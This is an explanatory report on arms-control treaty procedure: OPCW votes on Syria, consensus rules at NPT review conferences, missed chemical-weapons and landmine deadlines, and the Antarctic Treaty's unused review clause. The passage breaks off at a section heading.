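In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky, more than a decade after its final deadline. This eliminated the last of the world's declared stockpiles. Delegates at the 2023 review conference had already begun to speak of a "post-destruction phase", in which the OPCW's main task would be to stop chemical weapons from reappearing.

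Inspecting industry is central to that task. Governments declare the relevant plants each year, and inspectors visit a sample of them to check that the declarations are correct and that nobody is making banned chemicals. Britain's delegation welcomed the 2027 budget's return to 241 industry inspections in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* of November 2026.

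The OPCW also opened a new laboratory and training centre in May 2023, days before the review, with money from 57 countries, the European Union and other donors. The centre helps chemists from poorer countries learn to detect and analyse toxic chemicals, and the OPCW pairs their laboratories with better-equipped ones. In autumn 2026 the Executive Council unanimously approved measures to improve the analysis of biotoxins, poisons that living things produce. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* says that Britain had backed a draft to create a network of laboratories for this purpose, and that one biotoxin, epibatidine, is highly likely to have killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024.

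As the work changed, the OPCW's limit on how long staff can serve became harder to defend. Employees generally have to leave after seven years, a rule meant to prevent lifelong careers at the organisation. But the rule also forces out people who know how to handle chemical weapons, and the OPCW may need them again if a new member declares a stockpile or someone finds a hidden one. Many governments at the 2023 review conference wanted the rule relaxed, but the conference produced no final document and so gave no guidance. That November, the annual conference asked the Secretariat to retain the expertise gained on earlier missions, according to the OPCW (2023). It also encouraged members to share information through the OPCW's working group on terrorism.

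### The vote to name the attackers

In Syria, OPCW fact-finders could establish that a chemical attack had taken place but had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the OPCW and the United Nations set up a joint team to identify those responsible, and the team usually blamed Syrian government forces. According to the disarmament website The Trench, Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017, after the team had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun.

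Britain and eleven other countries sought a special session rather than wait for the next review. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that they requested it on 29 May 2018 and that more than 64 members had approved within weeks. The session opened on 26 June with a vote on the agenda. SIPRI records that members defeated five proposed amendments to the British draft and then adopted it on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the draft needed 71 of the 106 votes cast.

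The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructed the Secretariat to identify those behind attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the OPCW can offer technical help in identifying perpetrators if a government investigating an attack on its own territory asks for it. This limit became important in November 2026, when Ukraine published a national report accusing Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step.

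The new team reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. When Syria failed to comply, the annual conference suspended its voting rights in April 2021, the first time the OPCW had imposed such a penalty on a member.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
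|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's voting rights and some other privileges | 87 | 15 | 34 |
| December 2021 | Treat the aerosolised use of drugs acting on the central nervous system as inconsistent with law enforcement | 85 | 10 | 33 |
| November 2023 | Respond to Syria's continued non-compliance and to the threat of future attacks | 69 | 10 | 45 |

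The 2008 review left open whether police could use airborne anaesthetics. In a confined space, a cloud of anaesthetic that knocks out one person may kill another, and police can't control how much each person breathes in. The parties discussed the problem at two reviews without resolving it, and an annual conference settled it by vote in December 2021.

Reviews have therefore contributed less to the convention's development than the annual and special sessions, the Executive Council and the Secretariat. But a review conference is a special session of the same 193 members, under the same two-thirds rule. CBW Events notes that delegates at reviews have customarily decided matters of substance by consensus, though some governments considered putting the 2023 final document to a vote. The record thus supports letting a majority decide more than it supports meeting every year. The reviews also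 did useful work while the members still agreed on the main questions, as the 2003 action plans show.

### Did the majority exceed its powers?

Russia rejected the 2018 decision as soon as the members adopted it. Its head of delegation declared "categorical disagreement" and warned that the OPCW was being politicised and divided (Kalamanov, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, 2018). Russia argued that assigning blame was outside the organisation's mandate. Syria's ambassador maintained that nothing in the convention authorised the decision (Al-Sabbagh, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, 2018). China made a milder version of the complaint in June 2026, when its representative told the Security Council that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates (Xinhua, *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue*, 2026).

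Supporters of the decision could point to the convention's text, under which the annual conference oversees compliance and may consider any matter within the convention's scope. The rules on investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report any substance in their samples that might help to show where the weapons came from. Tracing a chemical's origin is a smaller task than naming the air force unit that dropped it, but the OPCW's team can't convict or punish anyone. It reports its findings and governments decide what to do about them, so it doesn't seem to take over the Security Council's powers. The suspension of 2021 had an even firmer legal basis, because Article XII expressly allows the conference to suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a violation.

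The minority's case is stronger on the 2021 decision about drugs that act on the central nervous system, which interprets the convention itself. The Vienna Convention's rule on interpretation requires agreement between all the parties, and ten voted against this decision. In a 2014 case on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions passed without Japan's support as such an agreement. A government that voted against the 2021 decision can still claim that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits police to use these drugs, though most members now reject that reading.

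Russia's warning about division has partly come true. Reuters (2018) reported that a counter-proposal backed by Russia lost by 82 votes to 30 in November 2018, and that later that day members faced their first vote on the budget, which they usually adopted by consensus. Members opposed to the investigation team have since voted against budgets that pay for it. The abstentions are another sign of strain, because the 69 governments that supported the November 2023 decision were little more than a third of the membership.

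The votes did not create the underlying disagreement, however. Russia had already used its veto in 2017 to end the earlier investigation, and in 2023 it objected to any mention of Syria's attacks, not only to the team that investigated them. Members have also continued to agree on other subjects, including the novichoks in 2019. Without the votes, the parties might have argued less about budgets, but they would have had no official findings on who carried out the attacks.

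### Syria's remaining weapons

A majority could order an investigation but could not get inspectors into Syria. The Assad government obstructed the OPCW for more than eleven years, according to the OPCW Executive Council's October 2025 decision, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors gained much better access only after Assad fell in December 2024. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites, and that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved.

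In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the Ghouta attack. The following month Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to its declaration. The annual conference had authorized the Executive Council in November 2025 to review the suspension of Syria's rights, and on 9 July the council restored them. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the council adopted it by consensus.

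In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that the bombs contained no chemical agent. The OPCW still didn't consider Syria's declaration complete, and 19 of the 26 questions it had raised about it since 2014 remained open. These open questions may involve large quantities of agents and munitions.

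In November, inspectors found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. Syria has asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and destruction. Landmines, damaged sites and missing records will slow the work.

### Preparing for 2028

The sixth review conference is due in 2028. Britain wants it to bring "substantial reform" of the inspection system and argues that the OPCW should prepare for new technologies, including artificial intelligence, before they change the threat. A working group open to all members spent about a year preparing for the 2023 review, so a similar group would start in 2027.

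Members can do much of what Britain wants without waiting for the review. They set the number of industry inspections through the budget, and the Executive Council can recommend technical changes to the inspection rules by the procedure used for the novichoks. A final document would still help the Secretariat plan, since it would set priorities for several years.

Iran's deputy foreign minister urged a return to a "culture of consensus" at the November 2026 conference, according to Mehr News Agency's *Chemical arms are unjustifiable under any circumstances*. At the same meeting, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. If delegates keep to consensus in 2028, Russia can block any final document that repeats the accusation.

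## Why can one state block a review conference?

One state can block an NPT review conference because the other parties choose not to outvote it. The rules let a two-thirds majority adopt a final document over objections, but the parties have never done this in eleven conferences.

### A vote that nobody calls

Rule 28 of the conference's rules of procedure, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), permits "no voting" on matters of substance "until all efforts to achieve consensus have been exhausted". If a delegation still wants a vote, the president must postpone it for 48 hours and keep looking for agreement. The text then passes if it wins two-thirds of the yes and no votes and the support of a majority of the states at the conference. About 130 states took part in 2026. If all had voted, 87 could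 have adopted a final document, and if 40 had abstained, 66 would have been enough.

The rules don't define when efforts are "exhausted", which leaves the decision largely to the president (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*). The timetable also makes a vote harder because presidents normally submit the final text on the last day, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023), when there is no time left for a 48-hour delay. The 2015 president produced her consolidated draft on the last day, and the 2022 president presented his the day before. To keep a vote possible, a president would have to finish the text earlier or persuade the parties to stay longer.

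The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Its members have used it on Syria and other subjects, but never to adopt a review conference's final document. The two treaties therefore differ mostly in their members' habits.

A majority cannot overrule a single member at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its rules of procedure (Conference on Disarmament, 2003) require it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". The requirement covers procedure as well as substance, so any one of the 65 members can block the programme of work for the year. Changing the rules also requires consensus, so any member can block an attempt to end the requirement. The conference last negotiated a treaty in 1996.

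### Why majorities hold back

A final document is only politically binding, however the parties adopt it. Suppose 120 states voted to tell Russia and the United States to halve their nuclear arsenals. Neither country would have to retire any warheads, and both could dismiss the text as the opinion of other governments. Ebo and Prizeman, who work for the UN's disarmament office, report that most states would consider an NPT outcome adopted without consensus politically weak.

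Governments also worry that a nuclear power might leave the treaty if the others kept outvoting it. Leaving would be a drastic response to a document without legal force, and a government that expected to lose every vote would more probably stop taking the reviews seriously. That could happen under consensus too. After the 2026 conference, which held no vote on the outcome, the American delegate said that the parties might have witnessed "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process", according to the United Nations.

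Each group of states also has something to lose from voting. The nuclear powers and their allies could expect to lose votes on disarmament and on the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, while Iran could expect to lose one on inspections. A delegation that resents another's objection this year may want to make its own in five years. Even in 1995, when the treaty expressly let a majority decide how long it would last, delegates understood that a bare majority would not be enough. The Acronym Institute explains that a treaty with limited means of verification depends heavily on its international credibility.

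### Three blocked texts

In 2015 the dispute was over the overdue conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The new draft told the UN secretary-general to convene it by 1 March 2016, to begin "a continuous process of negotiating and concluding a legally binding treaty", according to Arms Control Today's *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting*. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft. In its closing remarks, summarised in UNIDIR's *US Concluding Remarks at the 2015 NPT RevCon*, the United States said such a zone should come from the region itself, with the consent of all its states. The three parties had in effect blocked the text over the interests of Israel, whose consent mattered most but which attended only as an observer, without a vote.

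In 2022 Russia rejected two passages about safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops were occupying. The passages were part of a 35-page draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT* (2022). The Times of Israel's *Russia blocks adoption at UN of nuclear disarmament text* reports that the Russian delegate called the paragraphs he opposed "blatantly political" and said other countries also had problems with the text.

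| Year | Passage in dispute | Who refused it | Did the president present a text for adoption? | Position of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A deadline for the Middle East conference | United States, Britain and Canada | Yes | The Arab states would have accepted the draft despite its flaws |
| 2022 | Safety at the Zaporizhzhia plant | Russia | Yes | No other state openly opposed adoption |
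| 2026 | A sentence on Iran and nuclear weapons | Iran; the United States insisted on keeping it | No | Untested |

### The last day of the 2026 conference

*International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post, compares the drafts over which the 2026 dispute developed. The first draft by the conference president, Do Hung Viet, mentioned both the IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement and the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. By the second revision, he had removed Iran's name from both passages. The third revision restored it, in brackets, in a paragraph emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

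The sentence naming Iran would have added nothing to its existing obligations under the NPT. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that Iran objected to being named and to the removal of earlier language on the American and Israeli attacks. The United States would not drop the reference to Iran.

At midnight, as Friday 22 May began, Viet issued a final draft of eight pages, down from thirteen in the first. He had removed three passages that had caused trouble:

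- a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the arrangement under which the United States keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries;
- a paragraph on ridding the Korean peninsula of nuclear weapons;
- a reference to the IAEA's five safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant.

Russia had apparently objected to the last two. Rauf (2026) adds in *The Bomb Wins Again* that language on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems had also disappeared, after Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts. A state can therefore use consensus to remove a paragraph long before the conference decides on the whole text, and this attracts much less attention than blocking the whole text.

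In the morning the parties settled the dates of their next meetings. Viet then told them that they had no consensus and needed more consultations. When they reconvened at about five in the afternoon, he had to decide whether to put a text forward. Elbahtimy describes putting a text forward as one of a president's most powerful tools, because it forces objectors to object in public. A government willing to complain in private may not want to be seen destroying four weeks of work.

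Viet decided not to present the text and announced that the conference could not reach agreement. He later told reporters that he had wanted to protect his neutrality. Rauf reports that the idea came from China. Some delegations thanked Viet for not deepening their divisions, but Russia regretted his decision. The American delegate accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage".

### Who was to blame?

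Viet's choice also meant that he did not have to decide which country would be blamed. Iran would have had to block the draft if he had presented it with the sentence on Iran, and the United States would have had to block it if he had taken the sentence out. The headlines would have named a different country in each case, even though neither government's position would have changed.

Blaming one state can also hide how many others dislike a text. Ebo and Prizeman observe that states in the Conference on Disarmament can "hide behind" the delegation that breaks consensus. If five governments oppose a proposal and one of them is sure to object, the other four can stay silent and protect their reputations.

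Many states had some dissatisfaction to hide in 2026. Japan, South Korea and some European governments were unhappy about the late cuts. Many non-nuclear states complained that the draft didn't commit the nuclear powers to resume arms control talks. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, despite their quarrels. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) reports that many delegations raised concerns about the final draft in their closing remarks.

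But a state can dislike a text and still accept it. Viet told the conference that his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy", and a successful compromise would have produced many of the same complaints. In 2015 the Arab states said they would accept the draft even though it didn't meet their demands on disarmament or the Middle East (SIPRI 2016). In 2022 many governments were disappointed by the lack of new disarmament steps but were prepared to accept the text. Russia's claim that others shared its dissatisfaction was therefore true, but it doesn't show that any of them would have blocked the document.

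The evidence for blaming one state is strongest for 2022, when the president presented a text and only Russia openly opposed it. It is weaker for 2015, when disputes over disarmament dominated the conference and the American objection surprised some delegations (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails*, 2015). *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) cites an argument that agreement on the Middle East might not have saved the 2015 draft. Nobody can say who else would have objected in 2026, because Viet did not ask the delegations.

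### Ways around an objection

The most direct remedy is to vote. States did so in 2018 under a UN programme against the illegal trade in small arms, whose rules also allow voting but whose members had long relied on consensus. The United States asked for separate votes on two paragraphs that mentioned ammunition. Delegates held those votes, adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none and returned to consensus at later meetings. Voting evidently didn't wreck the programme, though none of its participants had a special position like that of the nuclear powers in the NPT.

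A chair can also publish a summary in their own name. According to United Nations records, the chair of the NPT's 2024 preparatory meeting tried to draft a factual summary that everyone could accept, but ended up issuing his reflections as a working paper. Such papers are not binding, but they can preserve ideas that governments later use. The IAEA's Additional Protocol drew on proposals made at the failed 1990 review, according to Hartwell and Spilman.

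Parties can agree on some parts of a text and set the rest aside. In 1985 they moved the most divisive subjects into a separate document, and in 2022 they created a working group on the review process after the main text failed. A similar attempt in 2026 failed, partly because China would not split the package. That objection has some logic, since a state that accepts a paragraph it dislikes in exchange for one it wants loses out if only the first survives. Partial agreement works best on subjects that no state needs to trade for something else.

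In some UN negotiations, a state allows a text to be adopted but declares that it is not bound by it. Russia and Belarus did this in 2023 with voluntary guidelines on managing ammunition. The official report recorded that the group had adopted its text "without a vote", because the parties could not agree to call it consensus. If the NPT parties used this approach, they would have a final document to work from, but a nuclear power could exempt itself from any disarmament steps it disliked.

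### Taking the text elsewhere

Supporters of a blocked treaty can take it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it. They did this with the test-ban treaty in 1996, after it failed to win consensus in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia submitted the text, and the Assembly adopted it although India voted against it. Russia agreed to this only as an exception that must not set a precedent.

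In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the adoption by consensus of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Some delegates argued that the treaty had enough support to count as consensus, but the president of the negotiations ruled that it did not. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

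The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty's text over a state's objection, but it cannot make that state ratify the treaty. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect without India's ratification, so India could still block it after being outvoted, and it has not yet entered into force. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any fifty states and entered into force in 2014.

The UN General Assembly is poorly suited to adopting an NPT final document. India, Israel and Pakistan could vote on it there although they have never joined the NPT, and the result would only be a recommendation.

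Willing states can also write a new treaty. When talks on landmines and later on cluster munitions stalled under the UN convention on inhumane weapons, which works by consensus, groups of governments negotiated separate bans. The rules for the 1997 landmine conference allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible. The UNIDIR (2023) paper on the Conference on Disarmament notes that these successes weakened one argument for a permanent negotiating forum, because governments had shown they could easily set up a new one.

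The nuclear ban followed the same path in 2017. None of the nuclear powers took part in the negotiations, and the only NATO member that did, the Netherlands, voted against the treaty. Rauf puts its membership at 99 states, more than half the number in the NPT. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so the members had none to destroy. A ban on landmines can still achieve a good deal without the largest military powers, because its members destroy their own mines and clear their own land.

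### The case for consensus

Defenders of the consensus rule argue that governments will accept limits on their weapons only if nobody can impose those limits on them. The rule reassures powerful states that they can join a negotiation without losing control of the result. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with helping to bring militarily important countries into the convention on inhumane weapons. The United States, Russia and China belong to that convention but not to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.

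Critics reply that these states may remain members and do nothing. All the nuclear powers still belong to the Conference on Disarmament, which has produced no treaty for thirty years. Consensus also doesn't guarantee that they will keep their promises, since they accepted the NPT's disarmament steps in 2000 and then abandoned several. Hartwell and Spilman find no clear relationship between an agreed final document and later progress on the treaty's goals.

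The case for requiring consensus is strongest for treaties that require particular countries to give up weapons, because a majority cannot disarm a state that refuses to join. It is weaker for a review's final document, which is only a political promise. Ebo and Prizeman suggest requiring consensus for decisions that governments must carry out at home and accepting a lower threshold for political declarations. They add that procedural decisions might not need consensus. The NPT's rules already let a simple majority decide procedure, but procedural disputes held up the 2005 conference, so changing the rules may achieve little unless governments are willing to use the new ones.

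The 2022 draft would have been a good candidate for a vote. Russia was the only open opponent, and it objected to only a small part of the text. Adopting the draft would not have changed anything at Zaporizhzhia, but it would have given the other parties a more recent plan than the one agreed in 2010 for matters on which they could act without Russia. A vote would also have set a precedent for voting on disarmament, which the other nuclear powers had their own reasons to avoid.

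## What happens when states miss disarmament deadlines?

A state that misses a disarmament deadline is in breach of the treaty but still has to disarm, because the deadline only sets the day by which it must do so. An expiry date ends the obligation. Suppose the thirty states in the missile treaty had five years to destroy every missile above the limit of 200. A state that still owned 230 in year six would have to destroy the extra 30 and explain the delay. If the treaty had expired in year five, the state could lawfully keep all 230.

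When a state misses a disarmament deadline, the other parties have to decide how to treat it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) faced this decision with the United States and Russia, which together had declared more than 90% of the world's known chemical weapons.

### The chemical weapons deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave governments until 29 April 2007, ten years after it took effect, to destroy their stockpiles. It also set interim targets of 20 per cent after five years and 45 per cent after seven. By April 2007 they had destroyed only about a quarter, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011). The convention allowed extensions, but none beyond 29 April 2012, fifteen years after it took effect.

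Five of the six governments with declared stockpiles asked for more time, and the annual conference agreed in December 2006, as the OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) records. Albania, the sixth, did not ask, but told the Executive Council two days before its deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) also notes that the United States requested the full five years but warned that it did not expect to finish even then.

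| Country | Extended deadline | Its own target, set in 2012 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | None requested | None | July 2007 |
| South Korea | December 2008 | None | July 2008 |
| India | April 2009 | None | March 2009 |
| Libya | December 2010, later April 2012 | December 2016 | Early 2014 for the most dangerous agents; 2017 for the rest |
| Russia | April 2012 | December 2015 | September 2017 |
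| United States | April 2012 | September 2023 | July 2023 |

By the end of 2011, according to the OPCW, the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its most dangerous agents, Russia 60 per cent and Libya 54 per cent. Russia had started late and relied partly on foreign money. In the United States, people living near the depots opposed incinerators, and Congress required other methods at the last two sites. A heating unit broke at Libya's plant in February 2011, just as the uprising against Gaddafi began, and a UN embargo then blocked the spare part. CBW Events reports that most governments attributed the delays to such technical and economic difficulties rather than unwillingness to disarm.

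### The decision of December 2011

The conference could not extend the deadline again. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the convention, and the Executive Council didn't consider formal penalties viable. Members instead relied on the conference's general power to promote the convention's aims.

The resulting decision, the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), required any late state to finish "in the shortest time possible", under inspection and at its own expense. Each had to submit a plan showing how much it would destroy every year and when it would finish, and report its progress at every regular meeting of the Executive Council. The director-general would report separately, based on the inspectors' findings. The annual conference and the review conference would also examine progress. Delegations from the council would visit Russia and the United States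 in alternate years, and Libya every two years, to see the plants and meet officials.

The decision noted that the reasons for the delay were "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states to destroy their weapons, and it did not describe lateness as a violation.

Members adopted the decision on 1 December 2011 by 101 votes to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. It wanted the conference to declare the late states non-compliant, report them to the United Nations, set a short time limit and call a special conference to review the decision.

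Iran's ambassador called the American delay in destroying chemical weapons "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" but didn't mention Russia, which had nearly six times as much left to destroy. The American ambassador dismissed the speech as a "political rant". Sergey Batsanov, a former chief Soviet and Russian negotiator on the Chemical Weapons Convention, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*.

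Iran's legal point was still sound. The decision said that no further extension was possible, so a state with weapons left in May 2012 had broken the convention. The United States was arguably following another of the convention's rules, which gives the highest priority to safety during destruction. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* doubts that this rule overrides the deadline and points out that the American delegation did not rely on it.

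Iran's remedies were less convincing than its objection to an open-ended timetable. Russia and the United States could have vetoed any action in the Security Council, and a shorter time limit would not have built the destruction plants the United States still lacked. But the late states did choose their own target dates, and Russia missed its target by 21 months without any penalty.

The 2014 article compares the decision to the procedures that some environmental treaties use to bring late states back into compliance without accusing them. Its author, who took part in the last stage of the CWC negotiations, recalls no discussion of such a procedure. Negotiators may have thought that the extension rule already covered delays.

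The Executive Council took a similar approach to the chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japan was going to miss the April 2012 deadline for destroying these too, and in February 2012 the council endorsed a new plan that Japan and China had written together. When the last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023, the OPCW (2023) noted that countries still had abandoned weapons to recover and destroy.

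### Asking for more time to clear mines

Unlike the CWC, the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention has no final cut-off for clearing mined land. Under *Article 5*, a country that can't finish within ten years can ask for up to ten more, and then ask again.

A government requesting an extension must state how much time it needs and why. It must describe the work done so far, the money and equipment available, and the conditions that prevent it from finishing. It must also explain how the delay will affect people, the economy and the environment. A repeat request must cover what the government did with the previous extension.

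The committee that studies these requests before the members decide on them does much of its work informally. In June 2025, it invited officials from six countries with approaching deadlines to a breakfast, where it explained the process and offered help (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

Roughly forty countries have asked for more time since the first fifteen did so in 2008, many of them more than once. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists thirteen requests made by October 2025, and Senegal added another in November. All thirteen except Argentina's included a multi-year work plan. Argentina is a special case because its request concerns the Falkland Islands, which it claims but Britain controls. Britain finished clearing the islands in 2020.

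Cambodia's first deadline was 1 January 2010, and the parties have extended it three times, by ten years, then six and then five. They unanimously approved the third extension, to 31 December 2030, in December 2025. By that month Cambodia had cleared 3,300 square kilometres and destroyed more than four million mines and other explosives, according to Hong (2025), in *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges*. This suggests considerable effort, but the new deadline is almost twenty-one years after the original one.

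The parties also extended Croatia's mine-clearance deadline, from 2009 to 2019 and then to March 2026, but that month Croatia declared that it had finished.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines is less patient with the system than the member states are. Its *Clear mines* calls the number of extensions alarming and argues that several countries could probably have avoided asking for one by starting earlier or working more efficiently.

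### Separate deadlines for stockpiles and clearance

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, also sets separate deadlines for destroying stockpiles and clearing land. It allows shorter clearance extensions than the landmine treaty does, so governments have to justify delays more often.

| Obligation | First deadline | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy landmine stockpiles | Four years | None |
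| Clear mined land | Ten years | Up to ten years, renewable |
| Destroy cluster munition stockpiles | Eight years | Up to four years, with more in exceptional circumstances |
| Clear cluster munition remnants | Ten years | Up to five years, renewable |

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by the end of 2023. Bulgaria and Peru needed extensions but finished within them. Clearing contaminated land is going much more slowly. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, cites an assessment that no affected member was on track to finish by the treaty's review conference in September 2026. Nine could finish by 2031 if they had enough money.

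The same contrast exists for landmines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, while 32 have finished clearing their land. The two tasks are too different for these figures to show that the stockpile deadline works better because it can't be extended. A government usually knows where its stockpile is and can destroy it in a few plants. Minefields may be unmapped or lie in a war zone, and a new conflict can undo years of clearance. Even without the option of an extension, Greece missed its March 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile and still had mines in 2026.

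### Do extensions teach states to ignore deadlines?

Optimists argue that extensions keep honest but slow governments in the treaty, where other members can examine their plans and offer help. Critics reply that each extension leads governments to expect that the next deadline won't bind them either.

Russia's figures partly support the critics. It destroyed somewhat over 4,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2011, the last full year before the final deadline. It then averaged about 2,800 tonnes a year until it destroyed the last of its 39,967 tonnes (OPCW 2017) in September 2017. The pressure may have eased once the deadline passed. But Russia mostly destroyed weapons where it stored them, so the annual total fell as plants finished destroying their local stocks. Six of the seven plants had closed by the end of 2015.

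The American case also fits neither view neatly. The United States announced in 2006 that it would miss its 2012 deadline, so the deadline can't have put much pressure on it. Yet it finished on 7 July 2023, twelve weeks before the date it had set in 2012. It may have chosen a comfortable date, but by 2012 it also had designs for the last two plants and could estimate the work better than negotiators had in the early 1990s.

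Both countries eventually destroyed everything they had declared, with inspectors present. The 2011 decision was probably only part of the reason, because both were already spending heavily on destruction and had little use for the weapons. It preserved the inspections and gave other members a published plan against which to measure further delay. Those members also kept up the pressure. The non-aligned members and China, for example, expressed "serious concern" about the missed deadline in a statement published by the OPCW (2013).

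The landmine record is more mixed. About a quarter of the countries that received extensions have finished, including Mozambique and Croatia. More than half of the affected members reduced their known contamination in 2024. But nine countries with clearance deadlines, including Chad, Niger and Nigeria, either cleared no land that year or didn't report any, according to Landmine Monitor. Some of the nine, such as Sudan, were at war. The case for extensions is weakest for countries that don't report their progress, because the committee has little to examine.

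These figures support giving more time to a state that has a credible plan and reports on it. They don't show that an earlier or stricter deadline would have produced faster results, because the countries with the most mines are also the most likely to ask for extensions.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries near Russia have left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

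Deadlines had little to do with the five governments' decisions to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They cited the security situation in their region, and none of them was among the fourteen states that asked in 2025 for more time to clear mines. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million stockpiled mines before their deadlines. Greece and Ukraine, the two members that still have stockpiles past the deadline for destroying them, remain in the treaty.

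Ukraine could not have left the Mine Ban Treaty quickly, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty instead, and it has since made and used new mines. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine is still fully bound by the treaty.

Stricter treatment of Greece probably would not have changed Finland's assessment of Russia, though critics of lenient deadlines could argue that years of tolerating Greece's stockpile made the treaty look weak. Because the departing states met their deadlines, they have to replace the mines they destroyed. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland intends to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*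 (2026).

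## Why do some review clauses go unused?

Parties to the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties hold a review about every five years, but nobody has ever called the review conference that the Antarctic Treaty allows. Its review provision is a *dormant clause*, one that the parties could use but don't. Governments may leave a clause dormant because they keep the treaty current in other ways, or because few of them care enough about it to hold a meeting.

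### A conference that any of 29 countries could demand

The Antarctic Treaty has 58 parties, of which 29 are *consultative parties* with a say in decisions at its annual meetings. The twelve original signatories hold this status permanently, and others earn it by doing substantial research on the continent. Article XII has allowed any consultative party to demand a review conference since June 1991 (National Archives of Australia, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959).

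The conference would give that party little new power to change the treaty. Delegates could approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the consultative parties. Every consultative party would then have to ratify the amendment before it took effect, so each would still have a veto. The consultative parties can already amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement.

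A review conference called to strengthen the Antarctic Treaty could end up giving parties a way to leave it. The treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause, but if an amendment approved by a review conference hasn't taken effect two years after the parties receive it, any party may give notice and leave two years later.

### Why nobody has called one

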